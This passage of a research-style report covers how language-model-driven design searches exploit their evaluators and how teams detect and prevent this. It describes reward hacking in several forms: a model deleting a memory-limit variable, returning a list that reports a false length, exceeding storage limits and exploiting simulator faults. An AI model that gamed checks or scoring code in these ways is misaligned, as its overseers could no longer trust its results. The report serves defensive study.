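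Replay could measure how often a given prompt produces an exploit, which is the chance $p$ in the loophole formula. Ten replays are too few for rare exploits, since one with a 5% chance would appear at least once only 40% of the time. Replay also uses the same evaluator, so a repeatable exploit looks the same as a repeatable discovery. Pelleriti and colleagues worked on mathematics and programming contests, not simulated designs. EvoReplay can remove parts of a program, but they publish no ablation results.

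In their records, about 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five passes before. An exploit that an inspector removes by hand may therefore soon return.

### False alarms and human review

Every test on this list will sometimes reject a valid design, and when exploits are rare, most of the rejected candidates may be valid. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found exploits in 2.3% of GPT-5's attempts at a set of complex tasks. According to Gabor and colleagues, the judge in that study missed 16.7% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest attempts. At those rates, among 1,000 candidates, the judge would catch 19 exploits, miss 4 and wrongly flag 45 honest candidates.

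Discarding the best candidate by mistake would hurt a search much more than discarding 45 ordinary ones, which would hardly matter. A strange design is probably more likely to look suspicious. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5's only false positive on a sound problem was a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter, and programs from design loops contain many such parameters.

Rescoring can mislead in the same way, because a design with no exploit can still score worse on different workloads. Mockingjay, a human-designed cache policy, beats the simple LRU policy by 7% on the standard benchmarks with prefetching. Gupta and colleagues found it 9.5% slower than LRU on traces of Google's own workloads in a four-core processor. Mockingjay contains no exploit, but its designers had developed it for different programs.

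Human reviewers can find missing-rule exploits by asking why a design works and whether it meets requirements that nobody wrote down. These exploits tend to pass tests that use refinement, perturbation or a second simulator. The solar and ArchAgent teams relied on human review, and Gupta and colleagues expect it to remain a bottleneck.

Reviewers need more than the score to detect exploits. Bérczi plotted how each evolved measure changed as the simulator simplified a shape, and logged every step at which the measure broke the rules. These showed when a perfect score came from weak test cases or faulty scoring. Whenever a candidate passed too easily, Bérczi added harder shapes. One formula had no violations on 71 test shapes, but a conjecture based on it turned out to have counterexamples. Bérczi added them to the test set, enlarged it to 100 difficult shapes and ran the search again. The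 new formula passed all 100.

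## How exploits are prevented, and at what cost

When a check uncovers an exploit, the usual fix is to add a rule to the scoring code. The code can then reject candidates that break the rule or subtract a penalty from their scores.

### Rejection and penalties

A penalty usually has the form

$$\text{objective} = \text{score} - w\times\text{violation}$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much each unit of violation costs. Take a cache policy with a storage limit of 48 KB. Its score is its percentage speed-up over LRU, and its violation is the number of kilobytes above the limit. The table gives the objective for four invented designs.

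| Storage | Score | $w$ = 0.01 | $w$ = 0.05 | $w$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 KB (legal) | 8.0 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 KB | 8.2 | 8.18 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 64 KB | 8.6 | 8.44 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 96 KB | 9.2 | 8.72 | 6.8 | −0.4 |

Breaking the rule improves a design's result whenever the extra storage adds more than $w$ per kilobyte to the score. At the lowest weight, the top-scoring design uses twice the permitted storage. At a weight of 0.05, the top-scoring design is still 2 KB over the limit, because the first extra kilobytes add the most to the score. The legal design scores highest only in the last column. If a false score can grow without limit, as in the circle-packing runs, no fixed weight can be relied on to prevent the exploit.

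Google Cloud's guide to preventing reward hacking warns AlphaEvolve users about this problem, though it is the vendor's own advice and gives no test results. It recommends raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that violators are invalid regardless of score. But stating a rule in the prompt does not enforce it, as ArchAgent's storage limit showed. For programs that contain forbidden commands, the guide recommends returning no score at all.

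Rejection avoids having to choose a weight, but it also discards near misses. Suppose a better cache policy needs two edits. The first adds a table, which raises storage to 56 KB and puts it over the limit. The second narrows the table's counters, which brings storage back under the limit at 47 KB. Each edit has a 1% chance per attempt. If the 56 KB version can stay in the pool as a parent, the search needs about 200 attempts. If the loop discards it, a single attempt has to make both edits, which takes about 10,000 attempts.

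Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of zero. When they let OpenEvolve retry failed programs, it turned one that had hit a 600-second time limit into one that finished in 2.6 seconds and was the best of its run. But the original program was faulty and hadn't broken a design rule. Strict rejection may not worsen results much. By Cheng and colleagues' count, ShinkaEvolve, which takes parents only from correct programs, produced the best solution in eight of 20 comparisons, and OpenEvolve, which has no such restriction, did so in nine. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

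A compromise is to rank every invalid candidate below every valid one, and to order the invalid ones by the size of their violation. *Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in a system that evolves processor components in ChampSim. The system estimates each design's chip area and power before simulating it. In the main experiments, a design that exceeds the starting design by more than 30% on either measure gets a negative score and an explanation that the model can use in later attempts. Rejecting designs before simulation also saves time. But the estimate relies on the candidate's own list of its storage structures, so a candidate could leave one out, as it could with `prefetcher_size()` in *ArchAgent v2*. *Agentic Architect* reports no search without the limits, so their effect is unknown.

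### Limits on what the model can edit

A loop can restrict which lines the model may change, and how much it may change at once. In Prism, a full rewrite let the model delete the variable that held the GPU memory limit. If the model could edit only a marked block, that variable could sit outside the block. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before that, they advise removing any code that does not need to evolve. For Prism, the model could write a single function, `find_placement`, while a fixed file did the rest:

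```
GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT = 80        # gigabytes
placement = [int(gpu) for gpu in find_placement(models)]
for gpu in gpus:
    if memory_used(gpu, placement) > GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT:
        reject(placement)
```

The second line copies the answer into an ordinary list, so returning a list that reports a false length gives no advantage. The function should also run in a separate process, because otherwise it could change the limit in memory. Google Cloud adds that the scoring code should be in a file the model can't see.

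Removing the simulator's internal code from the prompt can also make the search more efficient. In the Cloudcast problem, the model wasted attempts on irrelevant details when the prompt included that code. Cheng and colleagues published no counts, so it is unknown how much protection small edits give against exploits.

Limits on edits work mainly against scoring-code exploits. ArchAgent could change only the cache replacement policy but still produced an exploit, Policy12, because the ChampSim simulator mishandled one of the policy's permitted outputs. A size limit might not have stopped it either, because the edit may have been small.

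Restrictions can also exclude good designs. Gupta and colleagues ran two searches on traces of Google's workloads, both starting from Mockingjay and both free to rewrite the whole policy. The first kept Mockingjay's main algorithm and produced Policy61, which beat LRU by 5.4% with prefetching. The second discarded Mockingjay's key components and produced Policy62, which beat LRU by 8.2%. A rule protecting the original algorithm would have excluded the better policy. One search of each kind is too few to estimate how much performance such a rule would usually sacrifice.

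Restricting the search sometimes improves the result. When Kypriotis and colleagues started a search from LRU, it kept returning to Mockingjay's method of ranking blocks, so they banned that method in the prompt. The resulting policy, EVO-LRU, was 4.2% faster than LRU on one core, compared with 3.4% for the policy they evolved from Mockingjay.

### Fast simulators first

In staged evaluation, a fast simulator scores every candidate, a more faithful one checks the leaders, and hardware tests come last. Gupta and colleagues report that ChampSim can take 12 to 24 hours to evaluate one multi-core design. Suppose the full simulation takes 18 hours and a shortened one takes an hour. Running the full simulation on 1,000 candidates would take 18,000 machine-hours, while running the short one on all of them and the full one on the best 20 would take 1,360.

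Suppose 80 of the 1,000 candidates exploit a fault that exists only in the short simulation, and all of them outscore the legitimate designs. These exploits fill all 20 places and all fail the full simulation, so the team has spent 360 hours without checking any legitimate designs. To reach the best 20 legitimate designs, it would have to check 100 candidates, which takes 1,800 hours. If the 80 exploits are variations on four tricks, the team can group similar programs and test one from each group, which leaves 16 places for other designs.

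Grouping does not undo the damage to the search, because the exploits have already served as parents. To prevent this, the loop can run the full simulation on each candidate that sets a record before using it as a parent. If scores arrived in random order, only seven or eight of 1,000 candidates would set a record, though a steadily improving search would produce more. Every exploit that outscores the best legitimate candidate so far also needs a check. This adds five checks if 0.5% of candidates are exploits, but 80 checks if 8% are, and those 80 take 1,440 hours, more than the whole first stage.

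The short simulation can also misjudge designs that don't exploit it. Kypriotis and colleagues removed one recorded program from their search because replacement policies affected its speed only in short runs. On the programs used in the search, EVO-LRU was 4.9% faster than LRU, while Mockingjay was 5.9% faster. On programs the search had not used, EVO-LRU was 4.0% faster than LRU and Mockingjay was 1.7% faster. A first stage that passed on only the top scorer would have chosen Mockingjay, even though EVO-LRU did better on the unused programs.

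*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) proposes a much longer sequence for processor design. Each week it would start with 10,000 candidates. Language models would argue about their merits and keep 500, and mathematical models would reduce those to 20. A language model would then write a simulator for each remaining design. Five designs would reach an established simulator such as ChampSim, and one or two would advance towards deployment. These numbers are proposed, not measured. If 500 of the candidates, or 5%, were persuasive but false, they could take every place in the first two stages. The simulators written for each design would also be too new for anyone to have found their faults.

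Long simulations also give teams a reason to switch checks off. If ChampSim ran at half speed with its debugging checks on, an 18-hour evaluation would take 36 hours, and the same budget would cover half as many designs. ArchAgent ran without ChampSim's assertion about bypassed writes to save time, but that assertion is a single comparison and takes almost no time to run. It would have stayed in the optimised build if it had been written as an ordinary `if` statement. A team that needs speed can keep the few checks that protect the score and leave out the rest.

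### Randomised and multiple simulators

Another approach is to vary the simulator so that a candidate cannot rely on one version's faults. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of random noise, then ran them on the real robot. The behaviour carried over best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. Jakobi later proposed randomising every simulated feature that the designer does not trust. Similarly, a moderate amount of randomness worked best in the experiment with a learned video game.

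In the toy solar simulator, randomising where the rays start stops the slat exploit but not the stacked panels. If each ray starts from a random point in its cell instead of the centre, the slats no longer fit between the rays. On average the simulator counts 0.19 square metres of the panel as sunlit and adds 0.81 for the slats, which gives the correct total of 1.00. The stack of ten panels still scores 10, because the 1 mm tolerance has not changed. Randising that tolerance would expose the stack whenever the value fell below the 0.1 mm gap, but somebody would first have to suspect that the tolerance was a problem.

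A stricter method scores each candidate in several simulators and keeps the lowest score, so an exploit has to work in all of them. Suppose 0.5% of candidates exploit any given simulator, and one in ten of those exploits uses a fault that every simulator shares. With one simulator, a search of 1,000 candidates is almost certain to contain an exploit. With several, the chance falls to about 39%, but adding more simulators cannot lower it because 0.05% of candidates still exploit the shared fault. Such a fault is often a requirement that nobody coded, such as support for the solar panels.

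Using the lowest score from several simulators tends to underestimate a design's true value. If five simulators have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of their scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. This does little harm if it affects all designs equally, but the simulators may disagree most about unusual designs, which would then rank below familiar ones. The search also takes five times as much computing time as with one simulator, if all five are equally slow.

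### Building the leaders

A physical test can reveal a fault that all the simulators share. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), four language-model agents designed small robots from standard bricks, motors and, in some tasks, a custom 3D-printed part. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a wall or a rope, at one of three difficulty levels. The team built all 135 robots that passed one of these tasks in simulation, which took an estimated 240 hours.

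The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen early designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, gears came apart and frames sagged. One type of pin withstood 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, but the simulator used a value of 24.5. Many of these designs probably count as model-error exploits, because a corrected simulator rejected most of them. But making joints five times too strong inflates the scores of ordinary designs too, so the failures don't show that the agents had found anything unusual.

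One of the agents then improved the simulator. It requested bench measurements and compared simulations with videos of real runs, and it kept a change only if the change also held on runs set aside for validation. For new designs, the results were much better:

| Stage | Share of simulated passes that crossed the real course |
|---|---|
| First simulator, early designs | 0% |
| Improved simulator, all levels | 66% |
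| Improved simulator, levels 1 and 2 | 73% |
| Levels 1 and 2, after one round of redesign | 93% |

At the hardest level, only 42% of the designs that passed in simulation crossed when built. For the last row, each agent watched videos of its failed robot and could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator. The change counted only if it made the failed robot fail in simulation too. One agent saw its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a ridge and lowered the friction there from 0.39 to 0.30. The team built a new design only if it passed at least three of five simulations with randomised settings. Failures fell from 18 to 5.

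It is unclear how much the videos contributed. If every failed robot had had a second attempt with the same 73% chance of success, the total would also have risen to 93% (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.93). The failed cases were probably harder than average, so the videos probably helped, but no comparison group redesigned without them. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the simulator changes from that of the redesigns. They also did not test each agent's changes against other filmed runs.

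Physical tests are too slow to run on every candidate. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, about 120 for each robot built. A physical test also measures only what somebody decides to measure, as with the circuit that amplified radio waves from nearby computers. In *RoboBuilder*, the typical successful robot had 2.6 times as many pieces as the one with the fewest pieces for the same task, because passing required only crossing the obstacle.

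### What repeated patching leaves behind

Most teams combine these methods and add a patch whenever they find another exploit, as in the solar panel study. Each patch fixes a known fault, but others may remain even if a trial search then finds no exploit, and a much longer search could still find them. If 0.2% of candidates would exploit a remaining fault, a search of 200 candidates has a 67% chance of missing it, while a search of 10,000 will almost certainly find it.

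The faults that survive patching are also likely to be the hardest to notice. An exploit that quadruples the score attracts attention. After someone patches it, the next may add 20%, and a later one 3%, which looks like ordinary progress. The write exploit in ChampSim was already in that range when the team found it.

Patches that list what is forbidden miss exploits that aren't on the list. Google Cloud's guide tells users to reject programs that contain `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`, but the short program that returned a list with a false length contains none of them. Copying every answer into a plain list of numbers is safer because it defines what the evaluator accepts, rather than everything it should refuse. Patches can also exclude legitimate designs, as the solar connectivity test did with panels on thin poles.

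A patch in one team's simulator doesn't protect other teams. Gupta and colleagues published the ChampSim loophole. Kypriotis and colleagues cite their paper and also use ChampSim. Their policy, EVO-LRU, leaves an arriving block out of the cache if it is worth less than every block already there. They don't say whether this applies to writes. The result may well be sound, but a reader would need the code to check.

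Teams can save the exploits they find and rescore all of them after each change to the evaluator. This shows whether the change has brought back an old fault, and it takes little computation compared with a search. An inspection agent with a list of known exploits, like the one AlphaEvolve's users had, can look for them in a new problem.

A team could estimate how many faults remain by planting some. Suppose it plants ten without telling the inspectors, who then find six of them and twelve genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the inspectors have found about 60% of the genuine faults, so there are about twenty in total, of which eight remain. Genuine faults are probably harder to find, since the team was able to think of the planted ones, so more than eight are likely to remain.
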